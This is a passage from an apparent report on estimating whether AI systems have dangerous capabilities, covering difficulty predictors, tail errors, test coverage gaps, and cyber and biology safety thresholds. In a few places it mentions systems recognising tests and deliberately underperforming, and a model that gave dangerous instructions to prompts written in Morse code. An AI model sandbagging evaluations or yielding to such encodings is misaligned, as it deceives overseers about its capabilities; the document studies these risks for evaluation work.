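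For each system, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate the system's chance of success on an item from the item's ratings. They scored the predictor on AUC and calibration error. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, after sorting the predictions into ten bands, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. The table compares the predictor with a language model they trained to make the same predictions from the text of each question.

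| Items to predict | AUC, demand ratings | AUC, language model | Calibration error, demand ratings | Calibration error, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 point | 4 points |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2 points | 8 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 4 points | 12 points |

These are good results for 19 numbers per item, and the ratings had the biggest advantage on new benchmarks, where an evaluator most needs help. But the ranking got worse mainly for systems that reason at length before answering. The AUC for OpenAI's o1, the strongest system in the study, fell from 0.81 on new tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, which leaves too few failures to learn from.

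Written questions are also quite different from the kind of task that could be a decisive step. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, studied agent tasks, in which a system takes many actions using software tools. They fitted an item response model to the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including the hacking benchmark Cybench. They then tried to predict each task's difficulty relative to the rest of its benchmark without using any agent's results on that task.

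Their features included the length and structure of the task description and the benchmark it came from. They also had one AI system reason through the task in writing, then measured how uncertain several small language models were when predicting each word of that reasoning. They estimate that this takes about 4% of the text processing needed to run agents ten times on every task.

The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was 0.40 on familiar benchmarks and 0.23 on unseen ones. Length alone gave about 0.1 on both, so the features contain information about difficulty. But a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. An evaluator who used these predictions to estimate a new task's difficulty would still have about 97% of the uncertainty they started with.

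Krsteski and Meyer also found that AUC can be fairly high even when the difficulty estimates contain no useful information. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.72, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task. This problem doesn't affect Zhou and colleagues' scores, since they trained a separate predictor for each system, but a related one may. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.81, although such a predictor can't tell which tasks within a benchmark are harder. Zhou and colleagues' items range from date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, so much of a predictor's AUC could come from telling those apart, even if it couldn't tell a hard olympiad problem from a nearly impossible one.

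Predicting difficulty from features could still help identify unsolved tasks that are broken rather than hard. Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit of 138 software tasks that systems often failed, which found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them. One flawed task, whose description left out necessary information, had a predicted difficulty close to its benchmark's average, but its actual difficulty was about one and a half standard deviations higher. A gap like that is a good reason to inspect a task, but it doesn't prove the task is broken, because a sound task would show the same gap if it needed a skill that the features didn't capture.

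### Running out of scale

The demand scales have no upper limit in principle, but the rubrics stop at 5+. A step that only one person in a million can do belongs at about level 7 by the rule of thumb. It would still get 5+, the same rating as a task that one person in 10,000 can do. Evaluators can therefore use the rubrics to place an unsolved task in the top group, but not to measure how far above today's systems it is.

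Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their collection has very few good items in that group. Natural science knowledge had 699 level 5 items, but coverage at the top was low overall, and the best systems' success rate at that level was still well above zero. Cleaning may have removed some of the hardest items. GPT-4o checked each answer key, and the researchers removed the items whose answers it rated as surely wrong. A human judge reviewed 50 of the removed items, agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and couldn't tell for the other 62%. GPT-4o is presumably more likely to dispute a correct answer when the question is too hard for it.

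The choice of predictor also matters. Zhou and colleagues used a random forest, which sorts items with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reasoning level is above 3, and averages the results of training items with the same answers. An item beyond the training range gets the same answers as the hardest training items, and so the same prediction. If a system solves 40% of the hardest group, the forest predicts about 40% for a similar task whether it is at level 5 or level 9, however fine the rubric is. Krsteski and Meyer found a related problem when they compared prediction methods. A random forest did best on familiar benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.48, but worst on unseen ones, with 0.13. Linear regression reached 0.30 on the unseen benchmarks, although results varied a lot between benchmarks.

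The curves in the ability profiles keep falling as the level rises. A curve that passes through 50% at level 4.3 and 40% at level 5 gives 17% at level 7 and 6% at level 9. However, the fit includes an artificial result of 0% at level 20, which carries half of the total weight. Including this result is a sensible way to stabilise the estimate of the 50% point, but it provides no evidence about level 7.

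Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, running from 5 to 10+, for items that now get the top rating. The rater would have to tell a level 7 task from a level 9 one, probably without being able to solve either.

### Difficulty in bits

José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers behind the demand scales, avoids both the ceiling and the human-style ratings in *Artificiality's First Exam*. The items are sequences that a system has to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. A small language model serves as a reference, and the difficulty of a sequence is

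Kt = the smallest possible value of cost(hint) + log₂(steps)

A hint is any text that lets the reference model continue the sequence correctly. It adds −log₂ of the probability that the reference model gives it after seeing the start of the sequence. The steps are the tokens that the model processes to reach the answer, and they add log₂ of their number. For example, a hint with a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits and 1,024 steps add 10, for a difficulty of about 30 bits. Halving the hint's probability or doubling the number of steps adds one more bit.

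The generator starts from the rule, so the correct answer is known even if no system can find it. Of 151 sequences, 51 passed every check with the main reference model, including a check that no rule of similar complexity gave a different continuation. Difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success across 12 systems. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest system, the fitted chance of success fell below one in three at 190 bits, and the hardest sequence was at 380 bits. A weak model had therefore helped to grade puzzles well beyond the ability of a much stronger one, which is progress on the problem of unsolved items.

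Small probabilities are still hard to estimate from the scale. The logistic curve implied by the published values gives Sol a 0.7% chance at 380 bits. The set has 51 sequences, with too few near the top to tell whether the true figure is 0.7% or 5%. The range above Sol also depends on the reference model. With another model of the same size, it ran only from 178 to 187 bits.

The scale also doesn't measure the work that a strong system does. Sol has about an even chance of solving a sequence of 160 bits, which could take a search guided by the reference model 2¹⁶⁰ steps, or about 10⁴⁸. Sol can't be searching like that, so it must be much better at guessing which rules are likely. A step that a weak model would almost never find may be easy for a system that knows more. The calculated difficulty is also an upper limit, because the search for hints may have missed a shorter one. Both problems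 could lead an evaluator to underestimate a system.

Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step. Extending the method to laboratory work would be much harder, because the method relies on generating a problem from a known solution and having a cheap model check each hint.

### Fixed scales or a changing population

Zhou and colleagues also object more generally to the factor and item response models covered in earlier sections. Those models estimate abilities from whichever systems are in the pool. Human populations are stable enough for this to work, but the population of AI systems changes every few months. The researchers cite two studies, done a short time apart, that found different factors in language models. Adding new systems to a pool can change an old system's measured abilities even though the old system hasn't changed. An ability profile uses only one system's results,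 and a level 4 task stays at level 4 when new systems are released.

This is a good argument for using fixed scales to compare systems over time. It is less convincing as an argument about prediction, because a predictor trained on a single system's results can't learn from other systems. If one system has just completed a decisive step, that is important evidence about similar systems.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* pools the answers of 65 systems to 109,564 items from 163 tasks to predict how systems will score on tasks they haven't seen. Its model, like that of Hardy and colleagues, combines a general ability with narrower ones, but it has three narrower abilities, and any item can draw on all three. The researchers fitted the model to 55 systems, gave the other ten a few items from some of the tasks, and predicted their average scores on unseen tasks.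 They repeated this with 20 different splits of the systems. After 16 adaptively chosen items, the average error across 112 unseen tasks was under 7 points. Each actual score came from 128 items, so for scores near 50%, chance alone could account for as much as 3.5 points of that error.

Predicting 112 tasks from 16 answers is impressive, but the tasks were new only to the system being tested. The other 55 systems had already answered every item in them, and the model's difficulty estimates came from those answers. For a step that no system has attempted, the model would have no estimate of its difficulty or of the abilities it needs. The main analysis also left out reasoning systems, which include the most capable ones.

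### Why good scores can hide bad small probabilities

An average error of 7 percentage points is small when a system's scores range from 20% to 90%, but large when the true success rate on a step is 0.5%. Predicting 7.5% for that step would make the estimate for the whole pathway 15 times too high. Predicting 0% for a step that succeeds 5% of the time is an error of only 5 points, which is better than the study's average, but it would wrongly imply that the pathway is impossible.

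AUC can't reveal this kind of mistake because it depends only on the order of the predictions. If one predictor gives three tasks a 50%, 5% and 0.5% chance of success, and another gives them 50%, 20% and 10%, the two will always have the same AUC on those tasks, even though their predictions for the hardest task differ by a factor of 20.

Calibration error compares predicted probabilities with results, but its lowest band runs from 0% to 10%. A predictor might give 5% to each of 1,000 tasks when the true chance of success is 0.5% for half of them and 9.5% for the rest. The calibration error would be close to zero because the average in the band is right, even though some tasks are 19 times as likely to be solved as others. The error is also an average over all items, so being wrong by five points on the hardest 1% adds only 0.05 points to it.

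A better check is to collect the tasks with very low predictions and count the successes. A thousand tasks with a predicted chance of 0.5% each should produce about five successes. If there are 50, the predictions are too low by a factor of ten. Twenty tasks would be too few, because a short run of failures is weak evidence that the predictions are right. Multiple-choice questions are no use for this check, because a system can get them right by guessing. Zhou and colleagues' collection includes some with four options, and random guessing gets about a quarter of those right.

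### Demands that no rubric covers

The ratings cover only the demands that someone thought to include. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the system failed because of the second of four demands. If nobody had written a rubric for that demand, the task would have appeared well within the system's abilities, and the method would have confidently predicted that the system would succeed.

Something similar could easily happen with a laboratory step. The 18 rubrics apply to written questions, and Zhou and colleagues left out demands such as visual and auditory processing. None of the rubrics covers having steady hands or noticing that a sample looks wrong. Much of this know-how is tacit, meaning that skilled people can't fully put it into words, so a written description of the step will leave it out and a rater working from that description couldn't rate it.

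High accuracy on ordinary items doesn't show that the list is complete. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the 19 ratings predicted about as well as the full set, yet some of the other 13 presumably matter a great deal for a few items. A demand that decides the outcome of a handful of very hard tasks could likewise be missing from the list without anyone noticing.

If the ratings leave out a demand, a step usually looks easier than it is, so the system looks more dangerous than it is. Overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it, though it could lead a company to impose costly safeguards it doesn't need. The ratings can also underestimate the danger, because the levels reflect how many people can do something. For example, few people can recall obscure technical facts from many fields, so a step that requires this would get a high rating. It might still be easy for an AI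 system, because large language models are often good at such recall. Irregular's hacking challenges showed that judgements of difficulty can be far from the results.

Zhou and colleagues encourage evaluators to add rubrics for new demands. To find out how much a new demand matters, though, evaluators need results on tasks that require different amounts of it. For hands-on skill, this means trials with people in laboratories. The AI system doing the rating may also refuse to rate items on dangerous subjects. Zhou and colleagues dropped the 0.9% of items for which GPT-4o gave no usable rating, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filter had blocked them. A filter would probably block a much larger share of items about misuse.

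### Hiding the hardest items

Holding out whole tasks or benchmarks still leaves items across the full range of difficulty, which is also a limit of METR's comparison of curves. To test extrapolation, an evaluator would have to train the predictor only on items with no demand above level 3, then predict results at levels 4 and 5.

The existing data may be enough for a first attempt. Suppose the predictor gives a weak system an average chance of 0.5% on the 699 natural science items at level 5. If that is right, the system should solve three or four of them. If its true average chance is 5%, it should solve about 35. Removing the multiple-choice questions would shrink the set, but even 200 items would be enough to tell the two cases apart, because the expected number of successes would be one in the first and ten in the second.

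Weak systems are useful here because they can stand in for future strong systems. For a small model such as Llama-3.2-1B, which solved 22% of the whole collection, the open-ended items at level 5 are tail tasks. Much stronger systems have solved some of these items, so the evaluator can be fairly sure that those items aren't broken. Repeating the test with stronger and stronger systems would show whether the errors grow or shrink as capability rises. It would also allow the evaluator to compare methods fairly. A random forest trained only up to level 3 would treat a level 5 item like a level 3 item, so it would probably do badly. A linear model might do better, or it might be wrong by a factor of ten.

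Passing would show that a predictor works two levels beyond its training data, which is about the distance from level 5, where today's rubrics stop, to a step that one person in a million can do. That would justify some confidence in its prediction for such a step, if the step needs more of the same abilities as the easier items. If the step also needs a skill that none of those items required, its difficulty has to be estimated from tests that include the skill.

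## Testing decisive steps directly and deciding on thresholds

A company that can't rely on a prediction can test the decisive step itself, or something close to it. How much testing it needs depends on what it wants to claim. To justify stronger safeguards, it only has to show that its system has a dangerous capability, but to release the system without them, it has to show that the system lacks the capability, which is much harder.

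### Showing that a capability is present or absent

One verified success is enough to show that a system has a capability, but a system that fails might still succeed on the next attempt, on another version of the task or with a different prompt. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability. It mentions a system that gave out dangerous instructions when users wrote to it in Morse code, a flaw that nobody discovered until after its release.

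Predictions from test scores have the same asymmetry. The table uses the logistic, normal and Cauchy curves described earlier, for a step with a discrimination of 1.5.

| System's ability | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 above the step's difficulty | 95% | 96% | 87% |
| 4 below the step's difficulty | 0.25% | 0.02% | 6.7% |

Suppose the company will add safeguards if a system's chance of success is above 1%. For the stronger system, all three curves lead to the same decision. For the weaker one, two curves put the chance at or below 1% and the third puts it above, and results on ordinary items can't show which curve is right. Errors in the tail therefore matter most when the company claims that a system lacks a capability.

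A high score can also lead a company to conclude wrongly that a system has a capability, since the decisive step may need a narrow skill that the system lacks. The company can correct that mistake by testing the step. But if it wrongly concludes that a capability is absent, it has no reason to test further and may discover the mistake only when someone misuses the system.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests reducing a set of test results to one level, the difficulty at which a system's success rate falls to a chosen figure such as 10%. This level is a convenient way to report what a system can do, but treating harder tasks as out of reach would be risky, because a system with a 9% success rate may still succeed if an attacker keeps trying.

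### The argument from easier tasks

Absence can sometimes be shown without extending any curve. Suppose a pathway can't succeed without a particular step, and evaluators have an easier version of that step. If the system reliably fails the easier version, it should fail the real one too:

P(pathway) ≤ P(real step) ≤ P(easier version)

So 299 straight failures on the easier version would put the chance of success on the real step, and on the pathway, below 1% with 95% confidence. The evaluators don't need to know how much harder the real step is, and the easier version can be cheap and harmless enough to run 299 times.

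The easier version has to be easier for the AI system, and people may misjudge whether it is, as the results on Irregular's hacking challenges showed. Even a lower difficulty value in an item response model does not guarantee it. Suppose the easier version has difficulty 4 and discrimination 2, and the real step has difficulty 5 and discrimination 0.5. A system of ability 2 has a 1.8% chance on the easier version and an 18% chance on the real step, because the real step's flatter curve falls more slowly as ability decreases.

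A safer way to build the easier version is to take the real step and add help, such as a hint, better tools or a finished first stage, because a system that can do the step without help can nearly always do it with help. Adding help is harder when nobody knows the solution. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that evaluators who plant a flaw know the task's difficulty from how they built it, so the results set both an upper and a lower bound on a system's capability. Challenges on real products with no planted flaw have only an estimated difficulty, so failures on them are weaker evidence that a system lacks the capability.

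Evaluators also have to test what the system can do at its best. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in the first year of its safety policy, some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the system reason step by step or picking the best of several answers, though it judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. A capable system can also fail because of a small budget or a safety filter, or because it recognises the test and holds back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that systems may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Running more trials doesn't solve any of these problems, because the same cause affects every trial.

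Finally, the attacker must have no other route. Irregular points out that an attacker can usually carry out a threat with any of several combinations of capabilities, and that a system poses the risk if it has any one of them. A company therefore has to rule out every combination. Suppose there are five routes, and the company wants 95% confidence that their combined chance of success is below 1%. A cautious way to establish this is to show with 99% confidence that each route's chance is below 0.2%, which takes about 2,300 straight failures per route. Routes that nobody has thought of won't be tested. A person working with the system may also be able to do the step it fails, so the evaluators have to test the two together.

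The argument stops working once systems pass the easier version, because passing it gives little evidence about whether they can do the real step. Developers then need a harder version that systems still fail, and they may not have one.

### How gaps between tests delay a warning

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically what happens when harder tests are missing. The model places AI systems and tests on a single scale of danger and assumes that no system passes a test above its own level. The evaluator estimates a system's danger as the level of the hardest test it passes. Failures don't count, so the estimate is a lower limit.

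The tests have a sensitivity at each level of danger, which is high where there are many good tests and low where there are few. If a system has crossed a threshold, the chance that no test reveals it is

P(missed) = exp(−(r₁L₁ + r₂L₂ + …))

The threshold and the system's true level are the two ends of a range. Each L is the length of one part of that range, and each r is the sensitivity of the tests in that part. In one of the paper's examples, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. The published results correspond to a sensitivity of 0.5 throughout, which gives these chances of missing a system that has reached level 10:

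| Sensitivity of the tests | Threshold | Chance of missing the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at every level | 5 | 8% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 5 | 41% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 8 | 82% |

The third row is the closest to a decisive step, since nearly all the good tests lie below the threshold. Quadrupling the number of tests up to level 6 wouldn't change the 82%, because none of them lies above the threshold.

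The estimates are also biased downwards. With the tests in the second row, the formula gives an average estimate of 4.1 for a system at level 6 and 5.4 for a system at level 10. The true danger rises by 4 but the estimate rises by only 1.3, so anyone watching the estimates would think progress had slowed.

Average delay can be a misleading measure of a set of tests because it includes only the crossings that the tests eventually detected. When the sensitivity above level 6 dropped from 0.5 to 0.1, the share of crossings missed rose from under a tenth to two fifths, but the average delay before detection fell from about 1.5 units of progress to 1.27.

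If a test suite has good tests at low and very high levels but none in between, it won't show that systems have crossed a threshold in the gap until they reach the upper group. A company with thousands of ordinary items and one test of the decisive step could be in this position. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the level of current systems and tests of more severe dangers. A company that runs only the first kind may not notice a system crossing the threshold, and one that runs only the second won't see systems approaching it.

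The model is theoretical, and Bova and colleagues don't estimate sensitivities for any real set of tests. It also leaves out false positives and treats danger as a single quantity, although a system can be far more dangerous in hacking than in biology. But the basic result doesn't depend on these details. Tests can detect a crossing only if they are sensitive at or above the threshold, and using a psychometric model's predictions where such tests are missing introduces the model's tail errors.

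### A common threshold for cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to turn developers' differently worded thresholds into common minimum standards that outsiders could check. For misuse, they calculate expected yearly harm much as Murray and colleagues did, by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. They add up the extra harm from AI over all pathways and multiply the total by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 for a system that anyone can use through a public service, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for a system that anyone can download and modify. A system could therefore be acceptable to release to a few vetted partners but not to the public.

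Anterola and colleagues' illustrative figures suggest that public access to a system like Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cybercrime. To bring this down to $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of public access. They describe the inputs as their own assumptions and warn against using the figures for release decisions. The $1 billion comes from a California law that applies to single incidents, so comparing it with a yearly total is only a rough guide.

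About 73% of the $68 billion comes from common, low-skill crimes such as phishing. A company could greatly reduce the total by helping people block phishing, without making a sophisticated attack any less likely. Expected harm is a sensible basis for comparing risks, but people can easily overlook a decisive step when ordinary crime makes up most of the total.

To connect the calculation to real systems, Anterola and colleagues look for tests that meet three criteria from Murray and colleagues. Current systems must not be close to the maximum score, independent groups must have confirmed the results, and the test must measure something directly relevant to the risk. Cybench fails the first criterion because the best systems solve about 93% of it. BountyBench covers only one phase of an attack, so they use it as a secondary indicator. Their main choice is The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated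 company network, although they say the results still need independent replication.

Anterola and colleagues propose that a system should trigger stronger safeguards when its rate of complete attacks on this range is "distinguishable from zero", with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A company would fix the number of attempts in advance and calculate an exact confidence interval for the rate. The system would cross the threshold if the lower end of the interval were above zero. They want this rule to stop the decision from depending on a single lucky run.

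The rule doesn't do that. With one success in n attempts, the lower end of the exact 95% interval is

lower limit = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

The lower limit is 0.25% for one success in ten attempts and 0.0025% for one in a thousand. It is zero only when there are no successes, so the rule amounts to requiring at least one complete attack. That is a reasonable threshold, since a system that can't complete the range won't complete it by luck, and one verified completion shows that the rate isn't zero. Protecting against a single odd result would require a minimum above zero. A lower limit above 5%, for example, would take three successes in ten attempts. They avoided setting such a minimum because any specific positive figure is harder to defend than zero.

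The number of attempts matters much more than the interval. Here is the chance that a system crosses the threshold by completing at least one attack.

| True completion rate | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 59 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | over 99.9% |

If a system completes a task in 20% of attempts, a company that runs only three attempts will see no successes about half the time. A company that fixes the number of attempts in advance can't quit early, but it can still choose a small number. A common standard should therefore specify the number of attempts as well as the token budget.

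The proposal would have made a difference in April 2026. Anterola and colleagues count two complete runs out of ten for GPT-5.5 and six out of ten for Mythos Preview, so both would have crossed the threshold. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having High cyber capability, added safeguards and set up a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it did not require any action in response to Mythos Preview's stronger result. Anthropic still limited the model to selected partners, which shows that a company can respond without a formal threshold, but outsiders could not have held it to that restriction.

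The threshold is now too low to distinguish the best systems, which also complete AISI's harder Zero Energy range. Anterola and colleagues expected this and propose higher levels for finding flaws without human help and for attacking well-defended targets. Each new level needs a test that the best systems still fail, so AISI and others will have to keep building harder tests.

### Why biology gets no number

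Anterola and colleagues apply the same method to biological attacks and conclude that there is too little evidence to support a numerical threshold. In cybersecurity, they can compare estimates with reported breaches and runs on simulated networks, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Experts can estimate how likely a hypothetical group would be to complete a step, and careful interviews can make their answers more consistent, but there is no comparable record to check those answers against.

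No biological test meets all the requirements either. Questions about planning are too easy for current systems. Systems can still improve on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the best ones score about 52%, but it covers only part of the pathway. Anthropic's trials, which measure how much its systems help experts, come closer to covering the whole pathway, but other groups can't easily repeat them. In those trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the published figures have no margins of error, so nobody can tell whether 1.97 is really below 2 or whether Opus 4.6 is less helpful.

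Anterola and colleagues describe the threshold they would set if they had better data. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, with a range for each estimate, and a simulation would combine them. The threshold would be crossed if the overall chance of success at least doubled "at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios". Read literally, this means acting once there is a 10% chance that AI at least doubles the risk, which is a cautious standard. Suppose the best estimate for each of two systems is that it multiplies the chance of success by 1.5. If the 90th percentile is 1.8 for one and 2.5 for the other, only the one with the more uncertain estimate crosses the threshold. This gives developers a good incentive to collect better evidence, which could let them avoid unnecessary safeguards.

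Their further requirement is harder to justify. They would count AI's help only if it were concentrated at the stages that depend on materials, physical work or hands-on skill, because they think gains at the stages that mainly need information leave the overall chance unchanged. But under their own formula, those gains raise it. In the earlier example, help with four ordinary steps multiplied the overall chance by thirteen. A system that helped only at informational stages could likewise greatly increase the risk without meeting the requirement.

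### What developers' thresholds measure

The wording of developers' thresholds helps explain what kind of evidence they need. Anterola and colleagues compare three companies' policies as they stood in the first half of 2026.

| Company | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons, lower threshold | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automates complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Produces a new generation of systems in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
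| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help to add expected harm at a severe scale | Does the same for people with low to medium resources | Makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Anthropic | None | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds | Doubles the rate of progress expected without AI's help |

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind refers to a capability index in its cyber or biology thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a system can do, so task-specific tests are the natural evidence. Because Google DeepMind's thresholds describe added harm, the company also has to estimate who would use the system and what they could already do without it. The same test result could therefore meet one company's threshold but not the other's.

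For biology, the companies rely heavily on judgement. Anthropic's policy calls for a compelling argument that a system doesn't significantly increase the chance of catastrophe, and leaves the tests to the system card, the document a developer publishes about each new system. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a system had passed even the lower threshold. It also said that "many models already" passed the higher threshold, for new kinds of weapons, if the wording was read literally, and that this wording didn't match the risk it had in mind. Anthropic revised the higher threshold in May 2026.

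Companies have sometimes responded to this uncertainty by assuming that the capability is present. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High biological capability, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model did. Anthropic made a similar provisional decision for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This is a sensible default when nobody can show that the capability is absent, because an error about rare tasks then leads to extra safeguards instead of too few.

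Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a system with its existing safeguards if the system's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This meant claiming that the system lacked the threshold capabilities, with a margin for safety. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that its methods couldn't confidently predict such margins, so it used observation and rough estimates.

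A general index has a more direct use for thresholds on AI research, because these concern the overall rate of progress. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on Epoch's index. A company crosses it if its systems improve at least five times as fast as a fixed earlier trend over at least three months:

(C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁) ≥ 5 × r₀

C₁ and C₂ are the index scores of an older and a newer system, t₁ and t₂ are their release dates, and r₀ is the earlier trend. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, a rate of about 44 points a year. The trend from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, which didn't cross the threshold.

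Anterola and colleagues argue that this minimum is equivalent to Anthropic's doubling, because three months at five times the usual rate and a year at twice the usual rate both add one extra year of progress. The two are equivalent only in those exact cases. A company that progressed at four times the usual rate for a year would add three extra years of progress and meet Anthropic's definition of doubling, but it would never reach the proposed minimum. The index suits this question, but the rule should count total extra progress instead of requiring a particular speed.

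Even with a suitable index, a company may be unable to tell whether its model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling it out was getting harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". METR judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. By August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had reached their ceiling, and the company rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

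The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. A measurement that close to 2 can't settle whether the threshold was crossed, because both the recent rate and the trend it is compared with are uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July systems was low but found it plausible that the systems had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

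On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future systems and its overall rate of progress. Its policy allows this, because the threshold applies if the company observes or expects a doubling. Using forecasts lets a company act sooner. Benchmark scores measure only systems that already exist, so a company that waits for them will act late. However, outsiders can't check Anthropic's decision, because it has withheld its forecasts for future systems. Relying on a forecast is reasonable when it leads to more caution, but a company that used an unpublished forecast to declare itself below a threshold would deserve much less trust.

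### Missed capabilities and false alarms

How much evidence of absence a company needs depends on what each mistake would cost. A false alarm means unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release. A missed capability means releasing a dangerous system without enough protection. If p is the chance that the system has the capability, adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed capability)

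If missing a capability would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act when p is above 1%. If it would be 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. For the weaker system in the first table, the logistic curve's prediction of 0.25% is below the first threshold but above the second, so the decision can depend as much on how bad each error would be as on the test results.

False alarms can lead to safeguards that block biologists and security teams from doing legitimate work, and to delays that hold back whatever good the system would have done. They may also lead people to stop taking warnings seriously. Bova and colleagues describe a company under deadline pressure that dismisses early signs of danger as false positives and then looks for evidence to justify this. Song and colleagues discuss the general problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may turn out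 to be unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave too little time to act.

Some developers do accept delays. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced systems so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily a company can reverse them. A company can lift a safeguard that proves unnecessary. It can also restrict a system that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded. An open-weight release therefore needs stronger evidence that the system lacks a dangerous capability than a limited trial with known partners does.

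### A worked case

Suppose a company will add safeguards for one laboratory step if the chance that its system has the necessary skill is above 1%. Its previous system was 2 standard deviations above average on the general factor, and the step requires a skill level 3 standard deviations above average. The earlier calculation for narrow skills gives a chance between 0.02% and 1.2%, depending on how closely the skill follows general ability. The range extends above 1%, so the company could not clear even that system using general scores alone.

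The new system scores 3 on the general factor, which raises the range to between 7% and 32%. The whole range is above 1%, so the company adds safeguards for now and starts testing the step directly. Suppose a system with the skill would succeed on one attempt in ten, and one without it would never succeed. Each failure then makes it less likely that the system has the skill. The table gives the number of failures in a row needed to bring the chance below 1%.

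| Chance estimated from general scores | Failures needed on the real step | Failures needed on an easier version |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20 | 3 |
| 16% | 28 | 5 |
| 32% | 37 | 6 |

The general scores help the company decide whether to test and roughly how much. They are too uncertain to settle the decision, but across that uncertainty the number of attempts needed only ranges from 20 to 37. The company's assumption about how often a skilled system would succeed at the step matters more. If it would succeed on just one attempt in 50, the number of failures needed in the middle row would rise from 28 to 146.

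Since each attempt at the real step takes weeks, the company first tests the system on an easier version, at which a skilled system would succeed half the time. Five failures are then enough in the middle row, provided that the conditions of the easier-task argument hold. If there is a 10% chance that they don't, perhaps because the system recognises the test and deliberately fails every time, the chance that it has the skill never falls below 1.9%, however many times it fails. To get below 1%, the company must reduce that 10% to about 5%, for example by training the system to perform well on similar tasks or by looking for signs that it is holding back.

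If the system passes the easier version even once, the company can no longer use that test to argue that the system lacks the skill, but it still doesn't know whether the system can do the real step. The company then has to either keep the safeguards or test the real step. To conclude from that test that the skill is absent, it will need more than 28 failures, because the success on the easier version makes it more likely that the system has the skill. One verified success on the real step would be enough to make the safeguards permanent.
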